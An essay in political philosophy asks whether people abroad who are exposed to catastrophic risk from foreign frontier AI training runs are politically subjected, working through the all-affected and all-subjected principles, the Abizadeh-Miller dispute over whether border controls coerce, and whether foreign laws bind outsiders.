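# Whether exposure to catastrophic AI risk from abroad amounts to political subjection

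## What it means to be ruled and not merely affected

Democratic theory is partly about who is entitled to take part in which collective decisions. One common answer is that people should share in controlling any power that rules them. Being under such power is called political subjection, and philosophers disagree about whether it consists in being subject to force, being subject to law, or simply being at somebody's mercy, among other possibilities. The disagreement seldom matters much inside a single country, because the same government has all these kinds of power over the same people. It matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because a few companies, mostly in two countries, build these systems, and some of the harm the systems could do would reach people everywhere.

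Suppose a woman in Nairobi uses no AI products, like many people around her. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, estimates that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A company in California then starts training a new model. If the model later helps somebody build a biological weapon, or if its developers lose control of it, she may die. She can't vote in California, doesn't work for the company, and can't take her business elsewhere because she was never a customer. We can call her an exposed outsider, meaning someone who bears the risk of frontier AI but is neither a citizen or resident of the state where a company develops it nor a member of that company.

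A person exposed to catastrophic risk from a foreign company's AI training run could object that someone is gambling with her life, or that someone is governing her without giving her a voice. The first, if this is a wrong, resembles what a reckless driver does to a pedestrian. The two complaints are easily confused, but they call for different remedies. If the company adopted the most careful safety programme anyone could devise, the complaint about danger would shrink, maybe to almost nothing. The complaint about voice, if it was ever sound, would remain, because the rulers, however careful, would still be people nobody chose. If instead everyone on earth got a vote on the training run and she lost, she would have had her say but would be in as much danger as before.

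### Who builds frontier AI, and what could go wrong

Three of the leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in California. Computing capacity roughly indicates how AI development is distributed worldwide, although data centres also run finished models for customers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China about 10%, which leaves 18% for all other countries. Vashistha (2026) cites the estimate in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay that Newsroom America summarises in *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 people who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 found that three-quarters of them also worked for employers in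 the United States or China. Vashistha, who teaches computing at Cornell, argues that the billions of people elsewhere deserve a say in what AI is for and how it is governed.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control, where operators can no longer stop or correct what a system does. Systemic risks cover slower damage, such as harm to labour markets. The Nairobi woman has most to fear from weapons and loss of control. The worry about weapons has some evidence behind it. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, lays out the pessimists'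 reasoning as chains of steps. In one chain, some people want to cause as much harm as possible, AI makes destruction cheaper and reduces the skill it takes, and the result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Another begins when systems are hard to control and a developer releases one too early.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some think it too remote to plan around, while others rank it among the gravest dangers people face. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is partly because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. So nobody can tell the Nairobi woman how large her risk is. But her question doesn't need a precise figure as long as the chance isn't zero, because someone else has accepted a risk of death on her behalf even if that risk is small.

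The risk also spreads beyond the place where the data centre is. Travellers can carry a pathogen between countries, and software can copy itself over networks in seconds. Avoiding AI products would not protect someone in Kenya from either. Kenya has a nominee on the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Having a nominee on the panel therefore doesn't give Kenya a say in whether a training run goes ahead.

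### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Voting on the training run can't settle who should have a say in it, because someone must decide who can vote before anyone casts a ballot. If only Americans vote, for example, someone has already decided that Kenyans have no say, and a worldwide vote presupposes the opposite decision. Holding an earlier vote on who should vote raises the same problem, since someone must decide who can take part in that vote too.

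The boundary problem is the question of who belongs in the demos, the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. A democracy needs a rule about who takes part before it can begin, so it cannot use its own procedures to set that rule. The philosopher David Miller sets out this regress in a paper in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022).

Some philosophers conclude that the problem has no principled solution. One can then either keep the states that history happens to have produced or treat every boundary as permanently open to challenge by the people outside it. Miller rejects both options. People have redrawn boundaries and got democracies that work better, so existing borders can't be beyond criticism. And a demos whose membership is always in dispute will struggle to make coherent decisions over time. Keeping existing states also wouldn't address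 the Nairobi woman's question, because she asked why she has no say and would be told only that she is a foreigner.

Miller also thinks that most of the debate is too narrow. Miller distinguishes the constituency (who decides), the domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (which issues are up for decision). When these don't match, expanding the constituency is only one possible remedy. Even if decisions made in California wrongly affect people in Nairobi, it doesn't necessarily follow that people in Nairobi should help make them. Perhaps the decision-makers should keep the effects within their own borders, or leave certain gambles off the agenda.

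### The all-affected and all-subjected principles

Most attempts to solve the boundary problem appeal to one of these:

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subjected to a decision, law or power should have a say in it, and being affected is not enough.

Suppose a town bans lorries from its streets at night. Its residents must obey the ban or pay a fine. The lorries now pass through a village a few miles away, and the noise keeps the villagers awake. The ban affects the villagers, quite possibly more than it affects most of the townspeople, but it requires nothing of them at home. The all-affected principle would give them a say in the town's decision, whereas the all-subjected principle, on its usual reading, would not, though the town may still owe them relief from the noise.

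The all-affected principle goes back to a Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave it its best-known modern wording, called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost at once began to worry about it. Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that a friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because of what those elections do to his country. Fung and Gray begin with a case that comes close to AI. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which benefits some regions and brings worse storms to others. They add that even if the United States were well governed and its people supported the project, the losers abroad would have had no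 part in the decision, whereas the all-affected principle implies that everyone in the world should have had one.

Miller objects that a stake in a decision does not generally bring a right to help make it. A selection committee's choice matters a great deal to a job applicant, and she can demand a fair hearing on her merits, but no one proposes to give her a seat on the committee. Defenders of the all-affected principle cite a nuclear power station built just inside a border. The neighbours across the border surely have a complaint, but it could be that the builders ignored their safety, rather than that they had no say in the decision. Miller quotes the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, who writes that a right to just treatment is "quite different from being entitled to participate".

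The all-subjected principle starts from the more specific idea that governments command people and force them to comply. Since Locke and Rousseau, philosophers have held that this needs a special justification, which political rights help to supply because people who make the rules they must obey are in some sense governing themselves. Vuko Andrić, in the volume that Bowman edited, tries to derive the principle from the concept of democracy alone. Call the people who decide *A* and the people they decide over *B*. If democratic decisions are supposed to be acts of self-government, then *A* should be entitled to decide over *B* if and only if the two groups have exactly the same members. Supporters of either principle can accept this much, but they disagree about what it means to decide "over" people. If it means affecting them, the all-affected principle follows. If it means binding or coercing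 them, the all-subjected principle follows. Andrić finds the second reading more natural, because binding and coercing people is what we ordinarily mean by governing them. Anyone who believes that a power can rule people without binding or coercing them will reject that step.

Subjection also appeals because it seems to include fewer people. Almost any large decision affects somebody abroad, and the philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that the all-affected principle leads to giving virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Subjection seems to pick out roughly the people who can already vote, which its supporters count in its favour. Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius think this impression may well be false, and that every way of spelling out "subject to the law" has awkward results given what states actually do.

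A training run in California affects the woman in Nairobi. If the all-affected principle is right, she therefore has a claim to some say, and the remaining questions are how much and by what means. If the all-subjected principle is right, her claim depends on whether her exposure to the risk amounts to subjection. If it doesn't, she may be owed safety, honest warnings, or compensation, and still have no claim to share control. Excluding her on this ground depends on the "only" in "all and only the subjected", which makes subjection necessary for a say. Many authors assert just that subjection is sufficient.

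Goodin and Arrhenius also observe that subjection is arguably itself a way of being affected, one that matters more morally than others. If so, ruling people is one way of affecting them, and a defender of the all-subjected principle has to explain what makes this effect special.

### Coercion, legal authority and domination

Coercion is the most familiar candidate. To coerce someone is to override their will by threat or force, making them do something or refrain from doing it. On this account, political power must be justified to everyone it coerces, which is how Arash Abizadeh can argue that a state's border controls require justification to foreigners. Sean Gray, in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), notes that coercion also occurs in workplaces, universities, churches and families. The account looks unpromising for the woman in Nairobi, though, because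 nobody in California has threatened her or told her to do anything. A pandemic would wreck her plans and might kill her, but an earthquake could do the same without coercing her. Anyone who calls the training run coercive has to show what threat or force it involves.

On the next candidate, the legal-authority reading, a person is subjected only if a legal system claims to bind them. Goodin and Arrhenius begin with liability, on which you are subject to a law if a court could hold you to account for breaking it, however unlikely it is that one ever will. This sometimes covers people outside a state's borders, since states claim a right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency abroad. But it doesn't obviously cover the Nairobi woman's problem, because laws about training runs, where they exist, put duties on the developer and none on her. If subjection requires law, the risk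 from the run does not subject her, however large it is. On the opposing factual-power reading, a person is subjected if someone in fact holds enough power over them, with or without law. She is more likely to count as subjected on this reading, but its supporters still have to say how much power is enough.

Domination is the one account of being ruled that requires neither threats nor law. On this idea, which comes from the republican theory of freedom, people are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them and they don't control how that power is used. In Gray's example, the United States passes a law that lets heavy pollution drift into Canada, and Canadians seem to have democratic grounds for a say. If the government then drops the law, Canadians' air is no worse than before, but the United States could still pass the law at any time and Canadians couldn't prevent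 it. For Gray, the wrong lies in this continuing ability to decide, whether or not anyone uses it. The remedy need not be a full vote, because domination comes in degrees and people are owed enough standing to protect them from it.

Of these accounts, domination seems to fit the exposed outsider best, because the woman in Nairobi is at the developers' mercy even if the run goes perfectly. But the fit is imperfect. In Gray's example, the American government can pollute Canada if it wants to. The people who run an AI company can choose to risk a catastrophe in Nairobi, but they can't choose in the same way to cause one, and nearly all of them would be horrified if it happened. It is unclear whether a power to endanger someone counts as a power to interfere with her or is only carelessness on a very large scale.

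### Carrying the arguments over to AI

Philosophers seem to have rarely applied the all-subjected principle to catastrophic AI risk. In Bowman's volume, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg discuss whether AI systems themselves might one day qualify for a place in the demos. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) comes closer. It examines whether the people who decide how an AI behaves thereby coerce users who reject the norms built into it. An argument for democratic control on that basis has to show that such coercion is possible and unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent it. Even if it succeeds, this argument covers only users, and the woman in Nairobi isn't one. Work on democracy inside companies has a similar gap. Theorists have largely neglected whether people other than workers,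 such as suppliers and local communities, belong in a company's governance, as González-Ricoy and Magaña observe in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, and people on another continent are even further from that discussion.

The arguments therefore have to come from other cases, such as border controls, laws that apply abroad, greenhouse gas emissions and nuclear tests, and they may not apply to AI. A border guard orders a particular person to stop, whereas most AI developers have never thought about the woman in Nairobi. Emissions are already warming the planet, while the AI catastrophe she fears may never happen. An argument that depends on the guard's order, or on harm already under way, needs a different basis if it is to apply to an AI training run.

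## Border controls and the difference between coercing and preventing

Coercion looked unpromising for the woman in Nairobi because nobody in California had threatened her. Border controls are a better place to test the idea, since states use force there quite openly. They build fences, post armed guards, and detain and deport people. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that a democratic state that does this owes foreigners a part in deciding its border policy, and that it owes this even to foreigners who will never travel. The argument runs as follows:

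1. Coercion always invades the autonomy of the people subject to it.
2. A democratic state must therefore justify its coercive power to everyone subject to it, through a process in which they can take part.
3. Border law subjects foreigners to coercion as well as citizens.
4. So a democratic state owes foreigners a part in deciding how it controls its borders.

Under this conclusion, citizens and foreigners could still jointly agree to restrict entry, or to let each state run its own border. They wouldn't all need an equal say. Abizadeh suggests giving a weaker say to foreigners for whom entry is worth little, and perhaps the strongest say to citizens. But citizens would not be entitled to decide alone, as they now do almost everywhere.

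### Force, threats and people who stay at home

Autonomy here means having some control over one's own life. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Abizadeh gives it three conditions: the mental capacity to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence, meaning that nobody subjects the person to their will by coercion or manipulation. Coercion sometimes damages a person's capacities and sometimes leaves her too few options, but it always compromises her independence. A slave with a kindly master may have plenty of worthwhile options, but he still isn't independent if the master would beat him for leaving.

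Liberals, as Abizadeh uses the word, ask whether a state could justify its power to each person under it. Democrats also require that those people take part in deciding how the state uses that power. A wise autocrat with good laws might pass the liberal test but would fail the democratic one. By the democratic test, then, a state must do more for foreigners under its power than treat them fairly. The philosopher Ben Saunders, however, would give them rights instead of votes.

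States coerce people both by acts, as when a guard drags a man off a border fence, and by threats, as when a law makes crossing a crime. The guard acts directly on the man's body, while the law works through his own decision, because he knows that he may go to prison if he crosses. Abizadeh sets four conditions for a threat to subject someone to coercion. The person making the threat communicates to her that he will bring about some outcome if she does a certain thing. He does so because he thinks the outcome gives her a reason not to do it. She believes that doing it and suffering the outcome would be worse for her than neither. She also believes that he can and will carry out the threat. If the outcome is physical force against her, these conditions are enough, even if she doesn't change her behaviour or never wanted to do what he forbids.

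On this definition, Mexicans are subject to coercion by the United States whether its guards turn them back, they stay at home for fear of prison, or they slip across the border illegally. So are Zambians who have never thought of going there. Abizadeh compares border controls to the law against murder, to which people are subject whether or not they have ever wanted to kill anyone.

The conditions about belief don't fit the Zambian very well. If she has never heard of the US border patrol, she has no beliefs about what it will do, so nobody has succeeded in threatening her. But a state can also coerce people by authorising force against them, which it can do without telling them. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, gives the example of a secret directive that lets the police use force against someone. That person is subject to coercion even if she never finds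 out about the directive.

One reader worried that this would make almost any foreign law coercive. For instance, a Nigerian law against gay sex would threaten an American who has no plans to visit Nigeria. Abizadeh replies that such a law is addressed to people in Nigeria, whereas a border law is by its nature also addressed to people outside the country.

### Miller's reply

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, accepts that border controls may restrict freedom but denies that they give foreigners any democratic entitlement. Miller's reply depends on distinguishing coercion, which forces someone to do a fairly specific thing, from prevention, which closes off one option but leaves her free to choose among the others.

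Nguyen's thesis on the exchange, *The Debate of Immigration* (2014), contrasts two examples. A mugger who demands a woman's cash at knifepoint coerces her, because she has no acceptable alternative to complying. In the second example, Peter invites Jane to dinner at a Thai restaurant, and she says she will come only if he picks somewhere that isn't Thai. Peter can still choose any restaurant in town that isn't Thai, so it would be absurd to say that Jane has invaded his autonomy. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010), a blog post on the dispute, illustrates the same distinction with marriage. Someone who refuses to marry you prevents you from marrying them, but you can still marry somebody else.

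Miller thinks border controls stop people from doing one particular thing, entering the state, and that this is prevention rather than coercion. If a state were surrounded by a barrier that nobody could cross without permission, people who walked up to it would find their way blocked, but nobody would make them go anywhere in particular. Miller grants that officials coerce people when they handcuff them or force them onto planes, and denies only that exclusion as such is coercive. Similarly, a householder who refuses to let in an obnoxious neighbour doesn't coerce him by refusing, because the neighbour could do anything else instead. That remains true even if the householder eventually has to call the police and they drag the neighbour away.

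A Zambian who stays at home would face force only if she tried to cross the border, which Miller calls hypothetical coercion. Most of us would face force if we did many things we have never considered doing, and this doesn't seem to make our lives less autonomous.

Miller concedes that prevention comes closer to coercion as it closes off more options, and that anyone it leaves without an adequate range of them is owed a democratic justification. This concession will matter for AI.

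The Blog of the APA's *Dangerous Daydreams* (2024) also criticises the imaginary barrier, in response to a later book in which Miller again argues that controls need not be coercive. It points to the Trump administration's separation of migrant children from the adults travelling with them. It objects that philosophers defend restrictions in an imaginary world, when real people will resist restrictions and governments will use force against them. Miller could accept this as a criticism of what governments do, but his defence would then cover only a kind of border that hardly any state has.

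### Abizadeh's rejoinder

Abizadeh answers by splitting the disagreement into six propositions:

- A state may use force and threaten punishment only under public, general and impartially applied laws.
- Its laws are democratically legitimate only if the people subject to them have a right to take part in making them.
- The laws subject people to coercion by authorising force and threatening punishment.
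- That coercion is part of the reason why people have a right to take part.
- Authorising force and threatening punishment invade people's autonomy, at least presumptively.
- That invasion is also part of the reason why people have a right to take part.

Miller accepts the first proposition and, according to Abizadeh, has to reject the other five. The proposition about democratic legitimacy would be enough for the conclusion about borders, even for someone who accepts it for reasons unrelated to coercion or autonomy.

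Abizadeh traces Miller's view of whether laws coerce to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that a general law doesn't coerce people who know about it and can avoid the penalty. This confuses the penalty with the threat. Someone who obeys the law against murder avoids prison but is still threatened with it, and the threat is itself a form of coercion. Miller had criticised Hayek for this mistake in 1989, in a passage that Abizadeh quotes against him.

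On autonomy, Abizadeh changes the restaurant example so that Jane will kill Peter, or lock him up, if he goes to the Thai restaurant. He can still eat anywhere else, so by Miller's test she has merely prevented him from eating there, but surely she has coerced him. The original example left out force. Similarly, a happy servant may have all the options she could want and no wish to leave, but she isn't independent if her master would have her beaten for trying.

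Miller's hardest example for Abizadeh is a Scottish landowner who threatens to shoot, through his agents, anyone who sets foot on his remote island. Abizadeh says the landowner has coerced the whole human race, even though almost nobody wants to go there. Abizadeh observes that he is no more likely to want to commit murder than to want to land on the island, yet the law against murder also subjects him to coercion.

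Abizadeh agrees that the householder owes the neighbour no democratic justification for refusing entry. But the householder relies on the law of trespass, and the people subject to that law should have a part in making it. It would be strange for a democrat to hold that laws that merely forbid things need no democratic justification, because that would exempt most of property law and much of criminal law.

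Abizadeh seems to be right about threats. A threat to shoot someone is coercive no matter how many other options she has. Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, makes a similar point against a later version of Miller's argument, in which border controls remove only a few of the many places where a person might live. Autonomy requires having many options, but it also requires not being subject to someone else's will.

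The reply about the neighbour is weaker. Nguyen and James both think it misses Miller's point, and James observes in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* that the house was meant to stand for the state. A migrant and the state that excludes her share no legislature that could pass a law of trespass. But the lack of such a legislature is exactly what Abizadeh objects to.

A migrant and the state that excludes her share no legislature that could pass a law of trespass, but Abizadeh's complaint is precisely that they lack one.

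James thinks that Abizadeh's definition of coercion withstands Miller's criticism and that the real problem is who is subject to border law. He imagines that the happy servant's master has a rival, who would also beat any servant of his own who tried to leave. The happy servant is subject to her own master but not to the rival, however frightening he is. Similarly, James cycles past a maximum-security prison in his town without being subject to its guards, though he would be if he applied to visit. In the same way, the Zambian becomes subject to US border law when she takes steps towards going there, such as applying for a visa. Even then, James would give a democratic say only to people whose subjection is involuntary and indefinite.

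States also apply border controls far from the border. *Examining Hidden Coercion at State Borders* (2014) discusses the penalties that governments impose on airlines for carrying passengers without the right papers, which in effect make check-in staff enforce border controls. The Zambian is then coerced at an airport in her own country. But this happens only if she tries to travel, so it doesn't answer James's objection about people who never set out.

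### Whether illegitimacy makes coercion wrong

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff thinks that Abizadeh's conclusion wouldn't matter much even if it were true. Even if a state that controls its borders on its own is democratically illegitimate, he argues, it doesn't follow that the state is doing anything wrong or violating anybody's rights. If a dictator bans murder, the people under the ban had no part in making it, but a policeman who enforces it by stopping a stabbing does nothing wrong. Abizadeh and another philosopher, Maxime Lepoutre, have offered counter-arguments, which Steinhoff rejects.

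This is a good objection to anyone who infers wrongdoing directly from illegitimacy. It is less damaging to Abizadeh, who thinks he is only telling democrats what they are committed to. A democrat can approve of the policeman and still think that the dictator's subjects are entitled to make their own laws.

The objection is serious for the woman in Nairobi, though. If Steinhoff is right, she could prove that a training run was democratically illegitimate without giving the company a reason to stop it. She would have to show that the run wrongs her in some other way, perhaps by endangering her life without a good enough reason, which she could do without mentioning democracy.

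### Testing a training run for coercion

A training run fails Abizadeh's test for threats because the company isn't trying to make the woman do anything. It may publish warnings that its models could be dangerous, but the danger doesn't depend on whether she obeys the company. If a government threatened Kenya with an AI-run cyberattack unless it signed a trade deal, however, that would be ordinary coercion.

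The test for coercive acts is harder to apply. Someone abroad who has never heard of an AI company could still be coerced by it, since a secret directive can coerce people who know nothing about it. But Abizadeh requires an intentional act, or the authorisation of one, whose normal effect is to deprive a person in advance of the possibility of doing something. The company trains its model intentionally, and the normal effect is that it has a new model. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, training the model normally leaves the person abroad able to do everything they could do before.

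The company also does not authorise anyone to harm her. If a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen, the terrorist, not the company, releases it. If the developers lose control of the system, it does things they are trying to stop. Abizadeh leaves open that some acts without physical force could count as coercive, but such acts would still have to meet the condition about normal effects.

Under that condition, whether a run coerces the woman depends partly on how likely it is to kill her, and experts disagree about the odds. If a company went ahead with a run that it expected to kill most people on earth, death would be the normal effect, and the run would look much more like an attack. This dependence on the odds is awkward for Abizadeh, who wants coercion to be about how others treat a person and not about how badly her interests suffer.

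He also says that losing options to other people's intentional actions affects autonomy somewhat differently from losing them to an unpreventable natural disaster. An AI catastrophe would fall somewhere in between. It would start with actions that people chose and could have avoided, but hardly any of them would have intended the catastrophe.

### Whether a chance of death closes options

One could argue that the risk makes a person exposed to it less free even if the catastrophe never comes. Ferretti (2016) argues in *Risk imposition and freedom* that imposing a risk on someone reduces her overall freedom, meaning the range of actions she can take unimpeded.

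Suppose the woman in Nairobi is thinking of opening a shop, moving to Mombasa or going back to school, and a training run has a one in a thousand chance of killing her first. She can still choose any of the three, but her chance of living to do it has fallen by a tenth of a percent. A closed US border, by contrast, almost completely removes the option of moving to the US but doesn't affect the other three.

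So it is reasonable to say that the risk reduces her freedom a little, but this doesn't make it coercive. A reckless driver in Nairobi reduces her freedom in the same way, and he isn't governing her. Miller grants that border controls restrict freedom, but he doesn't think they create a democratic entitlement.

Miller's reasons for the distinction help the woman's case. He excuses prevention because it leaves people with other options, but a catastrophe would leave her with none. He dismisses hypothetical coercion because it depends on an action the person can avoid, but she can't avoid this risk by acting differently. Maffettone and Muldoon separate risks that depend largely on a person's own choices, such as those of a precarious career, from risks that arise from the basic structure of society and that the person can't easily opt out of, such as a recession. Her risk is much closer to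 the second kind. Miller also thinks that people are owed a democratic justification when prevention leaves them without adequate options, so a defender of the woman could argue that she has a stronger claim to one than most would-be migrants do.

The catastrophe, however, closes her options only if it happens. Until then, she has about the same range of options as before, so if that range was adequate, it presumably still is. Afterwards she is dead, and it is too late to give her a say. Her defender would have to argue that a small chance of losing every option already counts as having too few. Miller's distinction doesn't establish this, and it seems hard to believe when the chance is one in a thousand.

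Even exposure to certain death might not amount to political subjection. A murderer closes off every option his victim has, but her complaint isn't that he denied her a vote on the murder. Killing someone is usually worse than coercing her, but it is a different wrong. A mugger tries to direct what his victim does, as does a government that threatens people with prison, so it makes sense to ask who gave them the right to do so. An AI company that endangers a woman in Nairobi isn't trying to direct what she does.

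High stakes can't substitute for coercion. Miglino proposes judging how much coercion matters by the importance of the part of life it limits, how long it lasts and how many rules a person must obey. Autonomy in every part of life depends on survival, and the risk from AI may last for years, so exposure to it would score highly on importance and duration. But these criteria measure coercion, so they apply only where some exists. Abizadeh says explicitly that what people have at stake can affect how large a say they get only once they are already subject to coercion.

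A coercion theorist could instead point to the force that protects the training run. If the woman flew to California and tried to switch off the data centre, the police would stop her, and border officers might well have turned her back before that. The state is prepared to use force to protect the run from the people it endangers. On Abizadeh's view, this entitles her to a say in US border policy. It doesn't obviously entitle her to a say in the law of trespass, which is addressed to people in California, and still less in what the company trains. The police would also remove her from a bakery if she broke in to switch off the ovens, so their use of force isn't specific to the danger.

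The woman may still be ruled in some other way. Abizadeh limited the argument to coercion for reasons of method, and does not deny that other forms of political power also need justifying. But coercion is an awkward basis for her complaint, because she probably wants some government to make the company stop, by force if necessary. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* criticises both Abizadeh and Miller for treating coercion as suspect from the outset. For Kant, coercion is part of any system of law that secures everyone's freedom, and on that view the woman's grievance may be that nobody is coercing the company.

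## Laws that reach people abroad, and whether subjection requires law

Governments rule mostly by law, and a law can bind people who never meet a guard. The argument about borders may therefore have put too much weight on force. Perhaps a person is subject to a power when its laws claim to bind her. If so, the woman in Nairobi would need to identify a foreign law that claims to bind her in order to show that she is subject to a foreign power.

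At least one American statute applies to people abroad. It forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists, and Goodin and Arrhenius note in Bowman's volume that it explicitly covers foreigners outside the United States. Someone who has never visited the country would commit a crime under American law if she used her phone to send fifty dollars to a terrorist group.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also reaches beyond the territory of the people who made it. Under Article 2, it applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A Californian developer that sells in Europe must therefore appoint a representative there and, if its model is among the most capable, assess and reduce the serious risks it poses. The Act describes these as risks "at Union level", so it doesn't require the developer to consider risks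 to people in Kenya. If the developer kept a model out of Europe altogether, the Act would generally not apply.

Suppose the developer starts a training run in California that is legal there. The run might kill the woman in Nairobi, but no law requires her to do anything about it.

If subjection requires law, she has a claim to a say in the terrorism statute, which will probably never affect her life, and the developer has a claim to a say in the AI Act, but she has no claim to a say in the training run. This seems backwards, so either subjection doesn't require law or being subject to a law takes more than having a statute apply to you.

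### Goodin's worldwide electorate

In *Enfranchising all subjected, worldwide* (2016), Goodin drew a more radical conclusion from laws like the terrorism statute. He argued that the all-subjected principle, which its supporters had recommended as the moderate choice, would enfranchise people all over the world.

Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, presents, in order to answer it, the argument that everyone in the world should have a vote on laws that claim universal jurisdiction. A state that claims universal jurisdiction over a crime claims the right to prosecute it whoever commits it and wherever. Every existing state reportedly claims it over piracy, and many claim it over slavery, torture and genocide. The argument is that these laws give everyone a duty, and that a law subjects everyone to whom it gives a duty, however unlikely prosecution may be. As Beckman reads the argument,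 it also covers ordinary laws. A law against murder forbids people to kill each other, and if the wording alone decides who is subject to it, it applies to everyone in every country.

Beckman objects that universal jurisdiction is often limited. States claim it over piracy only in international waters. Swedish law makes sex with a child a crime wherever it happens, but allows prosecution only if the suspect is in Sweden. These limits narrow Goodin's argument but don't defeat it, because Beckman concedes that someone who evades prosecution has still broken the law.

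Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, accepts Goodin's conclusion about universal jurisdiction but denies that it counts against the all-subjected principle. A state that makes laws for foreigners without giving them a say is governing people who don't govern themselves, which a democrat ought to find troubling. There may be good enough reasons to do it anyway, as there probably are for laws against genocide, but it remains objectionable on democratic grounds. A state can avoid this objection by legislating only for people at home. That wouldn't be enough under the broad version of the all-affected principle that Goodin once defended, which counts people as affected by laws that a state could have made and didn't.

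This is a fair reply to Goodin, but it does little to help the woman in Nairobi. If the United States limited its terrorism statute to American territory, she would lose her claim to vote on the statute, and the training run would still go ahead.

*Extraterritoriality's Empire* makes a similar complaint on behalf of whole peoples. It argues that the right to self-determination entitles each people to choose the laws that govern its territory, and that foreign lawmakers violate this right when they subject a people to norms it hasn't freely endorsed. The natural remedy would be for the United States to get Kenya's agreement or stop legislating for Kenyans, neither of which would give Kenyans votes in America.

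### Who is subject to a law

Goodin's argument depends on what it takes to be subject to a law, which supporters of the principle had seldom explained. Goodin and Arrhenius judge each possible answer mainly by how well it matches present electorates, and they reject them all.

Most laws impose duties only under certain conditions, and there are two ways to read such a duty. Call the person *x*, the condition *y* and the duty *O*:

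- Narrow scope: for every *x*, if *y* is true of *x*, then *x* has duty *O*.
- Wide scope: every *x* has the duty to do *O* if *y*.

On the narrow reading, only people who make sausages in Bavaria are subject to a Bavarian law about how to make them. On the wide reading, everyone on earth is subject to it, because everyone has a standing duty to follow the recipe if they make sausages in Bavaria. Nearly everyone fulfils this duty by not making any there.

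Under the narrow reading, people who make sausages could vote on a law regulating sausage-making, but people who only eat them could not. Goodin and Arrhenius question whether we want polluters to vote on pollution laws when the people who drink the water can't. Applied to the AI Act, the same reading would give developers, but not the people at risk, a claim to help write the rules on AI risk.

The wide reading would give a vote to the people who eat the sausages, but for the wrong reason. They would get it because they might start making sausages, not because a bad sausage might poison them. Similarly, the woman in Nairobi would get a say in the AI Act because she might one day found an AI company and sell its models in Europe.

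One can also combine the readings, taking the territorial condition narrowly and the other conditions widely. Everyone in Bavaria would then be subject to the sausage law, but nobody in Kenya would. Goodin and Arrhenius think this comes closest to present practice, but object that it assumes the territorial limit that supporters of the principle were supposed to justify. The combined reading also does not address statutes that have no territorial limit.

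Another proposal is that you are subject to a law if breaking it would expose you to the institutions that enforce it. This test doesn't shrink the electorate much. An Australian who ran an illegal betting site in Sweden would be exposed to Swedish officials, who could shut it down even if they could never arrest him. Similarly, European officials can keep the Californian developer's model off their market without sending anyone to California.

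Miller has suggested requiring that a significant proportion of a state's laws apply to a person. This would exclude both the woman, who is bound by only a few American laws, and the developer, which is bound by only some European ones. But laws are hard to count, since a parliament can impose the same duties in one long statute or twenty short ones. The number of laws also seems irrelevant, since somebody bound only by the laws with the heaviest penalties is surely significantly subject to that state. If we instead weigh laws by how much they matter to people, we are asking how much people are affected.

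Subjection may come in degrees. A tourist is subject to local law for a week and a resident for decades. An American boy of seventeen will automatically come under the duty to register for the draft, whereas an Australian has to move to Sweden before a law about people living there applies to him. Goodin and Arrhenius compare the Australian to someone who builds a house next to a smoky factory and may be refused compensation under tort law because he knew about the smoke. The developer is in a rather similar position, since it can avoid the AI Act by not selling in Europe. The woman in Nairobi can't avoid the training run whatever she does, but she is automatically exposed to a danger rather than placed under a duty, as the American boy is.

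Their most relevant example for her purposes is that a government can go to war, leave a treaty, close the borders or declare an emergency without passing a law. People ought to have democratic control over these decisions for the same reason that they ought to have it over laws, yet a declaration of war need not bind them to do anything. They are subject to the war in the sense that people may be subject to flooding, which only means that they are exposed to it. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude from such cases that the all-subjected principle is probably best treated as part of the all-affected principle. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), they add that even on the most credible account of subjection to law, the all-subjected principle needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

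A supporter of the all-subjected principle could reply that citizens get a say about war because they belong to the demos, and that they belong to it because its laws bind them. This explains why Americans should control an American declaration of war without appealing to the war's effects on them. But it gives no say to the people the Americans would be bombing. That exclusion is a serious fault in the reply if being bombed counts as being ruled, and otherwise it is simply what the principle has always implied.

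Much of the case against the principle also relies on present electorates as the standard, which its supporters didn't have to accept. If the right rule would enfranchise some people who can't vote now, perhaps present electorates are wrong. The sausage law and the polluted river are more damaging, because in those cases the principle seems to favour the wrong people regardless of who can vote now.

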